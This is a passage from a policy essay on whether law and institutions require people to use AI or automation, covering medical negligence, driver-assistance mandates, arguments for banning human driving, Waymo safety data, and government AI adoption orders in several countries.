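Berz disagrees that superior performance would create the duty. She writes about English law, which gives more weight to professional opinion than *The T.J. Hooper* does. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Doctors who work without AI would normally be protected under *Bolam* as long as responsible colleagues do the same, but they could lose that protection under *Bolitho* if their colleagues' reasons for avoiding AI were illogical.

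Courts have used this power before. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor had not sent a patient with a head injury back to hospital for further tests. The chance of serious harm was small, but the court found the decision indefensible because the harm would be so grave. The same reasoning could one day apply to a doctor's decision to skip an AI check.

Berz gives several reasons why statistical superiority alone would not justify this. Software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor in the case. Software that does well in tests may not do as well in a hospital, and she cites research in which widely used models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. An improvement for most patients can hide extra misdiagnoses among ethnic minorities or people with rare conditions, as it did for the subgroup in the example.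 A doctor often cannot tell how the software reached its answer, and so has little basis for judging whether to trust it with a particular patient.

Berz would recognise a duty only if three conditions hold:

- A regulator has approved the tool for this use.
- A body with authority over medical practice has endorsed it. Her main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and devices work well enough to justify their cost.
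- Doctors have enough information about its purpose, training data and limits to use it sensibly.

If all three hold, a doctor would normally have to use the tool or explain why she did not. She could say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, but general unease about AI would not be enough. She could have a duty to *follow* a recommendation only if she could also understand, in clinical terms, why the software made it. Blindly following a recommendation that conflicted with other evidence could itself be negligent.

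The requirement to understand the software is harder to defend than the other two. Berz argues that the law cannot mandate what nobody can meaningfully evaluate, and that courts cannot apply the Hand formula without access to the data and design. But a large clinical trial could measure how many cancers a tool catches even if nobody knows how it catches them. Doctors rely on drugs in much the same way. Berz answers that drug regulation sets clear standards of safety and effectiveness, whereas the rules for validating AI are still underdeveloped. That is a reason to improve the trials, but it does not show that an opaque tool could never become compulsory. Explanations would still help a doctor to spot a patient whom the trial did not cover.

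Berz's view is closer to that of Froomkin and colleagues than it first appears. She grants that once a tool is generally accepted, professional custom could replace formal endorsement, and a doctor would have to justify departing from that custom. They differ mainly over how early the duty would begin and whether a court could impose it before a body such as NICE had acted.

### A right to demand AI

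Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, thinks the law is already too cautious about AI. She proposes a right to demand AI, a duty to deploy it wherever it outperforms people and, in some circumstances, a prohibition on human intervention. Her proposal covers medicine, public administration and transport, where it could lead to a ban on human driving. She also argues that the law should require employers to use AI software to tackle gender and racial pay gaps.

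Lobel's best argument is that lawmakers should compare machines with people on accuracy, access, transparency, the ability to trace failures, the prospects for improvement, and liability. A patient who dies because a doctor missed a tumour that software would have caught is as much a victim as one who dies from a software error. Yet laws on AI concentrate on software errors and often don't address the errors people make without AI. Doctors can't fully explain their judgements, so the objection that AI is a black box applies to them too, and they tend to overestimate their own accuracy.

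The case for prohibiting human intervention holds if people introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose software gets 20 diagnoses wrong in every 1,000, and doctors overrule it 20 times. If they correct five of its mistakes but spoil 15 correct diagnoses, errors rise from 20 to 30, and giving doctors the final word harms ten more patients per 1,000. If they instead correct 15 mistakes and spoil five correct diagnoses, errors fall to ten, and prohibiting doctors from overruling the software would harm patients. Researchers would need to measure what happens when doctors overrule the software, because showing that it beats doctors working alone doesn't establish which case is true.

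A right to demand AI is also easier to justify than a duty to accept it, because a patient who prefers a human diagnosis can still have one. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and she regards this as an irrational bias that the law should help correct. Some of these patients may misunderstand the risks, but others may care about who makes the decision. English law generally lets a competent adult refuse treatment for reasons her doctor thinks are foolish. Prohibiting human intervention would also erode people's capacity to take over when AI fails, the loss Froomkin and colleagues fear.

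### The rule for crowded airspace

Lobel says "virtually no" legal frameworks mandate automation where it has proved safest, but her own example from aviation contradicts this. She writes that international rules take humans out of the loop in the riskiest conditions, and cites the rules that let aircraft fly closer together if they use autopilot.

These rules apply in reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) airspace, roughly between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Aircraft there used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically because their instruments were not accurate enough for closer spacing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reduced the distance to 1,000 feet for suitably equipped aircraft, explaining in its *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Operations* (1997) that modern equipment could control altitude more precisely.

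An aircraft may enter Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum airspace only if it meets technical standards or the FAA authorises an exception, according to the regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Operations Within Airspace Designated as Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Airspace*. The standards, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require two independent systems for measuring altitude and at least one automatic system that can hold the aircraft within 65 feet of its chosen altitude.

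This is a legal mandate for automation, so Lobel's general claim is wrong, but it does not require AI. The FAA's *Interim Guidance 91-RVSM* (1994) defines an automatic altitude control system as any system designed to control the aircraft automatically to a reference altitude. A simple device that measures altitude and corrects any drift, as a thermostat does for temperature, would qualify.

The rule does not remove the pilot either. Federal regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, as Froomkin and colleagues note. In *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), the FAA expects pilots to learn what to do if equipment fails after they enter the airspace, and it gives separate guidance on severe turbulence. The equipment requirement depends on where the aircraft flies, not on bad weather, as Lobel's description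 might suggest. An operator without the equipment can fly lower.

The example is still useful to Lobel because it shows that lawmakers can require automation for a narrow task when they can say exactly how well it must perform. Engineers can check whether an aircraft holds its altitude to within 65 feet, but a hospital has no equally simple test of whether an AI system will diagnose its next patient correctly.

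### Has anyone been at fault for not using AI?

No court appears yet to have held a doctor or lawyer negligent simply for failing to use AI. Berz (2026) concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. Some of the institutional endorsement she says such a duty would require is beginning to appear, such as NICE guidance on AI software for stroke care and other uses. But endorsing a tool for certain uses does not by itself put a doctor at fault for working without it.

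Even if a court recognised the duty, patients could find it hard to win, because they would have to show that the AI check would probably have prevented their injury. Suppose that in the earlier example doctors miss cancers in 0.3% of patients without the check and 0.2% with it. The check catches only one in three of the cancers that doctors would otherwise miss. A patient who relied on these figures alone would fail, because she would normally have to prove a better-than-even chance. She could strengthen her case by running her old scan through the software, but she would need the version available at the time. Froomkin and colleagues recognise this problem but leave it aside. The problem could make the legal pressure on doctors weaker than they predict, although hospitals may adopt AI to avoid being sued at all.

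Insurers could create pressure to use AI without waiting for a court, for example by refusing to cover a radiologist who works without it. No malpractice insurer is publicly known to have treated working without AI as a fault. Some insurers have instead drafted exclusions for losses that AI causes, which makes using it riskier.

The closest lawyers have come to a penalty for not using AI is a smaller award of legal costs. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a Canadian judge was deciding how much of one side's legal costs the other side should pay. He questioned a charge for legal research and remarked that AI would no doubt have significantly reduced counsel's preparation time. He was ruling on whether the costs were reasonable, and he did not find the lawyers negligent. The remark still matters under the refusal test because a party whose lawyers work without AI might recover less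 of what it paid them.

The American Bar Association went a little further in Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, and said that lawyers might conceivably have to use these tools one day to do certain tasks competently. For now, it expects them to learn enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice about whether to use them. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whether to discipline a lawyer.

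The best-known court rulings since then have concerned careless use of AI rather than failure to use it. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist, and it warned that lawyers who fail to check AI-generated research risk severe sanctions. A lawyer who avoids AI does not run this risk, but if her rivals learn to use it carefully, clients and courts may stop paying for the extra hours she needs.

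## Driving: required assistance and a possible ban on human drivers

Doctors and lawyers may one day have to use AI because of court rulings, but governments already require car makers to install certain automatic systems in new cars. These rules apply to the manufacturer, so their effect on a driver depends on whether she can switch the systems off.

### What the law already requires of new cars

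The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which alerts drivers who exceed the speed limit, and systems that warn them when they are drowsy or distracted. It also requires automatic emergency braking, emergency lane-keeping and a crash data recorder. Most of these requirements have applied to every new car since July 2024. Distraction warnings and emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists followed in July 2026.

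The driver can overrule most of these systems, but nobody can deactivate the crash recorder. She can switch off speed assistance, and even when it is on, it must let her go faster. She can override emergency braking and lane-keeping, or switch them off one at a time through a series of steps. All three come back on the next time she starts the car. According to a recital reproduced by Lexaris, drivers may need to switch off speed assistance because bad weather or conflicting road markings can cause false warnings.

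The Regulation doesn't require any of these systems to use AI. It specifies what a system must do and mostly leaves the method to the manufacturer. For example, speed assistance can read road signs with a camera, which usually involves machine learning, or get the limit from an electronic map, which doesn't have to. The Regulation refers to the EU's AI Act only in its article on automated vehicles, which can drive for a time without continuous supervision.

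In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 1, 2029. These vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The rule generally bars manufacturers from fitting a control solely for turning the braking off, so American drivers would have less say than European ones over whether it stays on.

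On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the 2029 automatic emergency braking deadline by two years, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Some headlines, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, said the deadline had changed, but the FenderBender article describes a proposed rule. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

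Nearly all new American cars already have emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it, and by the end of 2023 they had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The mandate would mainly require them to improve it. NHTSA now worries that some cars would fail the standard and become illegal to sell, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

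An American provision on impaired driving goes much further, because it could let a car stop a person from driving on a particular trip. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law directs NHTSA to require technology that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation", as quoted in Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026). The options include sensors for alcohol in the cabin air, fingertip readers and scanners that track eye or head movements, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*.

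NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline for this rule. In February 2026 it told Congress that detection near the legal alcohol limit had an "unacceptably high" error rate, and by late October it still had not proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). The statute gives manufacturers at least two years to comply after a final rule, so the requirement cannot take effect in 2027, contrary to rumours. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, also rejects the claim that the government will switch cars off remotely.

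Even a very low error rate would affect many people. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. A car makers' association used a false alarm rate of one trip in 10,000 as an illustration. At that rate, the technology would wrongly stop or limit about 62,000 trips a day.

| System | Status for new cars | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU speed assistance | In force | Switch it off or drive faster anyway |
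| EU drowsiness and distraction warnings | In force | Ignore the warning |
| EU emergency braking and lane-keeping | In force | Override them or switch them off |
| EU crash recorder | In force | Nothing |
| US emergency braking | Due 2029, perhaps 2031 | No dedicated off switch |
| US impaired-driving prevention | No proposed rule yet | Probably nothing during that trip |

### The case for banning human driving

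Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars are good enough. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others without their consent. Society accepts the danger of ordinary driving because people need to travel, but punishes drunk driving because the extra danger is avoidable. Once a driverless car can make the same trip with less risk to third parties, a sober person who drives also adds an avoidable danger and is therefore, in their phrase, the moral equivalent of a drunk robot.

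Their argument applies only to cars that need no human supervision on ordinary roads. They expect people to stop paying attention in a car that nearly always drives well. A driver may then need more than 30 seconds to work out what is happening around her. They also think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard expect a milder law than their slogan suggests. Owners keep their cars for about a decade, and they doubt that any government could win support for outlawing all manual driving. They think a legislature would more plausibly require new cars to be driverless, with no manual option, or forbid people to drive a car manually if it can drive itself.

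Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, set out a similar argument more carefully. They attach four conditions:

- Driverless cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary ones.
- They cost about the same.
- They are as effective and reliable at getting people where they want to go.
- They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

Their main premise is that when two ways of achieving something are equally available, effective and costly, a person must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. They would count even an extra 5 or 10% as significant. They defend this by pointing to drunk driving, which is wrong even though a drinker may have to wait until she is sober or find another driver. A person who could travel just as easily in a driverless car has less of an excuse than the drinker.

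This argument shows at most that driving would be wrong, and a state doesn't ban everything that is wrong. Bhargava and Berkey therefore compare driverless cars with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine protects a community better when more people take it, and driverless cars should become safer as more of them share the road and coordinate. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. That is 110 lives per percentage point at 10% and about 241 at 90%. A person who refuses to switch therefore makes everyone else's driverless car less useful.

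They add that the usual objections to compulsory vaccination are weaker here. Nobody has to accept an injection, and a passenger faces less of the same risk she faced as a driver, whereas a vaccine can add new risks through side effects. They conclude that a state could ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads. People could keep using old cars during a transition, because many could not afford to replace them at once. They could also still drive on private tracks.

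Passengers would probably face a new kind of risk. Sparrow and Howard point out that all cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. A faulty update could make thousands of cars fail on the same morning, while human drivers mostly make mistakes separately. Driverless cars might still cause fewer deaths overall, but passengers would be exchanging one risk for another, as people do when they are vaccinated.

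### What drivers would lose

Bhargava and Berkey treat the lost pleasure of driving as a modest loss. They argue that nobody excuses a drunk driver because she enjoyed her drinks, and that people who love driving can use a race track. This is a good answer about pleasure, but a race track is no substitute for people who value driving because no company comes between them and the journey.

Privacy is part of the same objection. The EU requires drowsiness and distraction systems to delete their data immediately after processing and to keep it from third parties. A legislature could restrict what driverless cars record, but a company that sells rides would still need to know where each passenger wants to go.

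The four conditions partly address objections about cost and rural access, because the argument does not apply to people for whom a driverless car is unavailable or much more expensive. Bhargava and Berkey make the comparison person by person, and note that an extra $5 may be modest on a long road trip but not on a drive to the supermarket. The conditions could therefore be met in central Phoenix but not for decades in a village with poor mobile coverage, yet a national ban on selling ordinary cars would apply to both places. Bhargava and Berkey also define a driverless car as one that can drive anywhere in any driving conditions, and no such vehicle exists yet.

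Safer alternatives are harder for Bhargava and Berkey to address. They can fairly say that a bus is often slower and less flexible than a car, so their premise doesn't require people to take it. But a driver who goes at 25 mph instead of 30 arrives only a few minutes later and puts pedestrians in less danger. If people must accept modest burdens to avoid imposing significant risks, she may already have a duty to slow down. Bhargava and Berkey might accept this, since they already accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong today, but many readers will see it as a reason to doubt the premise.

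Governments have been reluctant to go even that far. The EU chose a speed-limit system that drivers can switch off, though it could have required cars to obey the limits. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* lists roundabouts, street lighting and speed enforcement as cheap measures that already work, and none of them requires anyone to give up driving.

### Allowing driverless cars without requiring them

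Kelsey Piper strongly supports driverless cars, but she argues in The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* that a government can allow something good without making it compulsory. She would let good drivers keep driving and take licences away from dangerous ones. Courts now hesitate to revoke dangerous drivers' licences because people without one may be unable to get to work or buy food, but driverless cars would let them do both.

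Her proposal could save more lives than a general ban. Sparrow and Howard note that a small share of drivers causes most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. In an invented example, 90 careful drivers each impose 5 units of risk and 10 dangerous drivers each impose 55. The total is 1,000 and the average is 10, so the 90 careful drivers are all safer than average.

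| Who switches to driverless cars | Total risk if each car imposes 8 | Total risk if each car imposes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the ten dangerous drivers | 530 | 490 |
| Everyone | 800 | 400 |

At a risk of 8 units, the driverless car is safer than the average driver, but a general ban leaves more risk on the road than Piper's policy because it moves 90 careful people into a car that drives worse than they do. At 4 units the general ban is safer, although switching only the ten dangerous drivers achieves 85% of its benefit. The example assumes that the authorities know who the dangerous drivers are, which they often learn only after a crash. It also leaves out any gain from cars coordinating with each other.

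Sparrow and Howard think this problem will be short-lived, since engineers who can build a car that outperforms the average driver should soon be able to build one that outperforms the best. If they are right, the case for a ban will get stronger with time. Until then, justifying a ban requires evidence that driverless cars outperform *careful* drivers.

### How safe driverless cars are now

The best evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo (2026) reported on March 19 that its cars had driven over 170 million miles without a human driver and had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same conditions. Waymo has since extended the analysis to 220.6 million miles, through March 2026, and now puts the reduction at 94%, or about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50.

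The comparison group is human drivers of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, weighted toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. The comparison leaves out freeway driving and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo describes this as a comparison with the status quo, which is the right one for judging whether its service makes the roads safer today. It doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, careful person in a modern car.

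The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4% higher.

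The institute's 68% is lower than Waymo's 92% largely because the institute counted every crash that a person would typically report to the police, including those that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, it found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The institute's researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes in their cleaned data. They also relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record is not evidence about driverless cars in general.

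### Why the data say little about deaths

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told The New Republic that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The arithmetic supports him. About 36,640 people died on American roads last year, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the human rate is

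$$\frac{36{,}640}{3.3\times 10^{12}} \approx 1.1 \text{ deaths per 100 million miles.}$$

If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, the expected number of deaths $\lambda$ would be the human death rate per mile times the miles driven. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda}$.

| Miles driven | Expected deaths at the human rate | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
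| 170 million | 1.9 | 15% |
| 220.6 million | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 11 | Less than 0.01% |

Even a record of no deaths over 220.6 million miles would therefore prove little, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one in eleven chance of achieving it. If Waymo's true death rate were half the human rate, it would average 5.5 deaths per billion miles. A fleet at the human rate would have five or fewer deaths over that distance only about 4% of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence of an improvement. But Waymo would have only about an even chance of getting a count that low. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

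The calculation is rough because the national rate includes fast rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than the city streets in Waymo's analysis. A fair benchmark would probably be lower, so Waymo would need even more miles.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths because those crashes are more common, and chance could not plausibly explain three crashes where 50 were expected. Deaths would very likely fall too. But a rare high-speed failure that has not yet appeared in the injury figures could still kill people, and Waymo has little experience of snow. These results make a good case for letting Waymo operate in the cities where it has driven most, but they fall far short of supporting a ban on human drivers.

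### How driving could become impractical without a ban

Sparrow and Howard also describe how people might stop driving before any law forbids it. A person who injures someone while driving a car that could have driven itself might lose a negligence suit. Insurers would charge less for driverless travel. Manufacturers would save money by leaving out the steering wheel and pedals, and hire companies would prefer cars without them.

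In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile while the car's driving software was on, though they still have to supervise it. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, already carries passengers in vehicles with no steering wheel.

A discount for driverless travel does not by itself make driving more expensive. Human drivers might even pay less for insurance, because the cars around them would crash less often. But their premiums could rise if careful drivers switched first. Suppose that insuring each careful driver in the earlier example costs $500 a year and each dangerous one $5,500. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $1,000 to break even. If half the careful drivers then switch to driverless cars, the price for everyone else rises to about $1,409, which pushes more careful drivers to switch. If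 the dangerous drivers lose their licences instead, the price falls to $500. Insurers could also keep prices low for careful drivers by tracking how each customer drives.

Road design could exclude human drivers more completely than prices do. Sparrow and Howard imagine cities removing traffic lights and signs once cars can coordinate electronically at junctions. A person could not safely drive there even if the law allowed it. This would be a radical monopoly in Illich's sense, with human drivers in the position of his pedestrians. San Francisco's Market Street is a small, imperfect example. The city barred private cars from much of the street in 2020 and let Waymo's cars in during 2025. It also admitted some ride-hailing cars with human drivers, so the rule separates private from commercial vehicles and does not exclude human drivers.

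If fewer people held driving licences, the pressure to restrict human driving would grow. If teenagers can get around without learning to drive, driving schools lose customers and lessons become harder to find. Fewer voters would then object to closing a road to human drivers.

All of this would take a long time in the United States. The country has 285 million registered vehicles, while Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis there. The New Republic cites a forecast by S&P Global Mobility that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light vehicle market in 2035.

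No government appears to have proposed a general ban on human driving. American politicians have more often tried to restrict driverless cars. Washington state and Massachusetts have considered requiring a human driver in autonomous vehicles. In The Argument's poll, 41% of respondents wanted their own city or town to ban self-driving cars, while 28% wanted to allow them.

### Who can stop the car

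A person driving her own car decides when to leave, which way to go and whether to turn back. A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination and can end the ride early, but the company sets the service area and picks the route. The company can also close a customer's account or withdraw every car at once. Waymo, for example, suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept away one of its cars.

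Governments can also take a whole fleet of driverless cars off the road with one order. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which General Motors owned, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. The order removed all of Cruise's driverless cars from the state's roads, whereas the department would have had to suspend human drivers' licences one by one.

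A power cut in San Francisco tested this kind of control on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation contributed to the outage, which left about 130,000 customers without power and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that staff fell behind.

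Such a backlog can grow quickly. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute, 1,200 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes. The same number of human drivers would also have been slow and confused, but they would not have been waiting for the same small group of people. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

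The consequences were limited because most people in San Francisco travel by other means. If one company's driverless cars carried most of the city's traffic, the same suspension would have stopped most car travel, including trips by people with an urgent reason to leave.

Responsibility for the streets was also divided. The state licenses robotaxis in California, so San Francisco could not have revoked Waymo's permits. City officials asked residents to stay off the roads, and Waymo decided to pause its service and have its cars pull over, then return to their depots in groups.

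California has since given public officials more direct control. Under a law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can tell an operator to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the operator must instruct its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid it. This should help fire engines get through, but it also lets officials clear an area of driverless cars without dealing with anyone inside them. A robotaxi passenger whose child is on the other side of a police cordon would first have to persuade the company, while a human driver could explain the situation at the cordon.

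## AI in government decisions: encouraged, ordered and written into law

Safety rules for cars mostly bind manufacturers, but a government can order its own officials to use AI. Such an order also affects the people whose claims those officials decide, because those people usually have no other office to go to.

These orders differ in strength. If a clerk who decides housing benefit claims has *permission* to use an AI system, the choice is hers. An *adoption target* sets the share of her department's work that should use AI, which may not include hers. *Compulsory training* requires her to take a course. A *duty to consult* the system, or the stronger *duty to follow* it, applies to every claim she decides. With an *automatic decision*, the system settles the claim without her seeing it.

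| Arrangement | What the official must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keep AI out of the task | Official documents in several Irish departments |
| Permission | Nothing | American judges drafting opinions |
| Adoption target | Help the department meet it | United Arab Emirates, half of government by 2028 |
| Compulsory training | Take a course | Uttar Pradesh, India |
| Duty to consult | Consider the result before deciding | Bail decisions in Kentucky |
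| Duty to follow | Apply the result | Home care in Arkansas from 2016 |
| Automatic decision | Nothing, because no official takes part | Some licence renewals in Abu Dhabi |

The scale ranks rules by how tightly they bind an official in a particular case, but a less binding rule can put more pressure on officials. For example, a target that can end a minister's career may change an office more than a course that every employee must take.

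### Bans and permission

Irish ministers recently had to tell parliament how their departments use AI, and the answers that The Irish Times collected vary widely. Foreign Affairs does not let officials generate policy documents, speeches or press releases with AI. Health bans generative AI in official work unless the department has approved a business case. Transport bans it for drafting answers to parliamentary questions but allows it for first drafts of some other documents. Enterprise allows it in most situations where it makes work more efficient, including to support decisions, and holds staff "100 per cent responsible" for the output.

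Most of these bans concern who writes a document, so they wouldn't stop a department from using software to score applicants. But they reverse the refusal test, because an official can safely avoid AI and may be at fault for using it. They also keep staff in practice at writing.

American judges may use AI in their work, and nobody penalises those who decline. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe how Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, began in 2024 to ask AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. They point out that any judge can do the same while drafting, and may have no duty to disclose it. The people in a case cannot choose whether their judge uses AI, and may never learn whether the judge did.

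### What the White House memorandum orders

The main American order is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf, addressed it to the heads of all of them in April. It directs agencies to accelerate their use of AI, but its text doesn't support the conclusion that federal employees now have to use it. Readers could easily draw that conclusion from coverage such as Gourley's *White House orders federal agencies to accelerate AI adoption*, though the headline accurately describes the order to agencies.

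The binding duties mostly concern planning. Each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, and the largest agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy listing their current and planned uses of AI. Every agency also had to publish either a plan for complying with the memorandum or a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to. A small agency can therefore refuse AI altogether if it does so in writing, but a large one would find that harder because it must also explain how it will expand its use of AI.

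OMB's memorandum only "encouraged" the federal workforce to embrace AI. It gave employees a responsibility to know how to use AI responsibly in their work, which was the closest it came to a personal duty. It set no penalty for employees who never used AI, though their agencies could still order them to use it.

OMB set much stricter requirements for stopping the use of AI than for starting it. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and public services. An agency must test such a system before deploying it, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who operate it, and give people a timely human review when appropriate. If a use does not meet the minimum standards, the agency must safely discontinue it.

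However, an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Suppose a benefits office has let most of its clerks go and then finds that it cannot properly test its software without suspending it for three months. It could argue that a suspension would stop payments. Its case for a waiver would be stronger the fewer clerks it had kept, because it would depend more on the software. The officer must certify each waiver annually, report it to OMB and normally publish a summary, which should discourage casual use.

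M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* treats the two administrations' approaches as broadly continuous. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy and outdated procurement, according to the White House (2025). Most of M-25-21 fits an effort to remove those obstacles better than a plan to compel anyone to use AI.

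### Targets in Britain and the Emirates

In March 2025 the British government adopted what it called a mantra: nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Pinsent Masons' *AI 'mantra' to drive UK government 'digitalisation'* (2025) reports it as a commitment to have AI perform tasks that officials now do. Read literally, the mantra would take officials off those tasks, so it is closer to a ban on people doing the work than to a requirement that they use a tool. But there is no penalty for ignoring it, and ministers have not said who decides when AI is better.

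British guidance for individual civil servants is milder. The Government Digital Service's AI Playbook, introduced in *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), gives ten principles for officials to follow when they use AI but leaves open whether they should use it. The government prefers to pilot systems before expanding them. Its planned assistant for jobseekers, built on Anthropic's chatbot Claude, was due to start with a limited rollout in 2026, according to City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services*.

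The encouragement to use AI could become firmer. Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, argued in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026) that the service of tomorrow "must look very different from the Service of today". She is leading a review that will cover the implications of AI, alongside an update to the civil service code, according to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*. If the updated code included a clause on using AI, it would bind officials, unlike a mantra.

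The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious target. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which acts on people's behalf, within two years. It will assess ministers, directors general and entire departments partly on how fast they make the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. That makes adoption an employer mandate for ministers. A month later the cabinet approved a first package of services and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, The National reported in *UAE to train 80000 government workers in agentic AI under high-tech drive* (2026). By late November, 17 partners had joined the programme, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

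It is hard to know what counts as half of a government. WAM, the state news agency, reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Dubai's electricity and water authority says it turned 16 of its 21 services into autonomous, AI-enhanced ones in under 90 days. WAM adds that 13 of the 16 rely on the same framework for reconciling payments. An authority can therefore automate one shared step and report that it has transformed most of its services. Officials who have two years to reach a percentage target will probably look for such steps first, much as Meta's engineers found ways to use more tokens.

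Governments can also pay for adoption. Schneier and Sanders describe an American programme that pays companies to use AI to reject "wasteful" requests for treatment under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. Companies in the programme don't have to reject any requests, but they earn less if they approve more of them.

### A course for 1.7 million people

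An order in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh requires government staff to take a course on AI, but not to use AI. Banerjee's *AI Now Mandatory For 1.7 Million UP Staff* (2026), whose headline in the Free Press Journal overstates the order, reports that employees in 63 departments must complete three online courses, including an introduction to AI, by a deadline or face disciplinary action.

The order may still lead to a requirement to use AI. It calls technical proficiency a compulsory skill, and officials told the newspaper that they expect AI tools to help staff handle files faster and AI-based monitoring to show which departments have complaints pending. Once managers can see every delay, employees who work slowly without AI are more likely to have to explain why.

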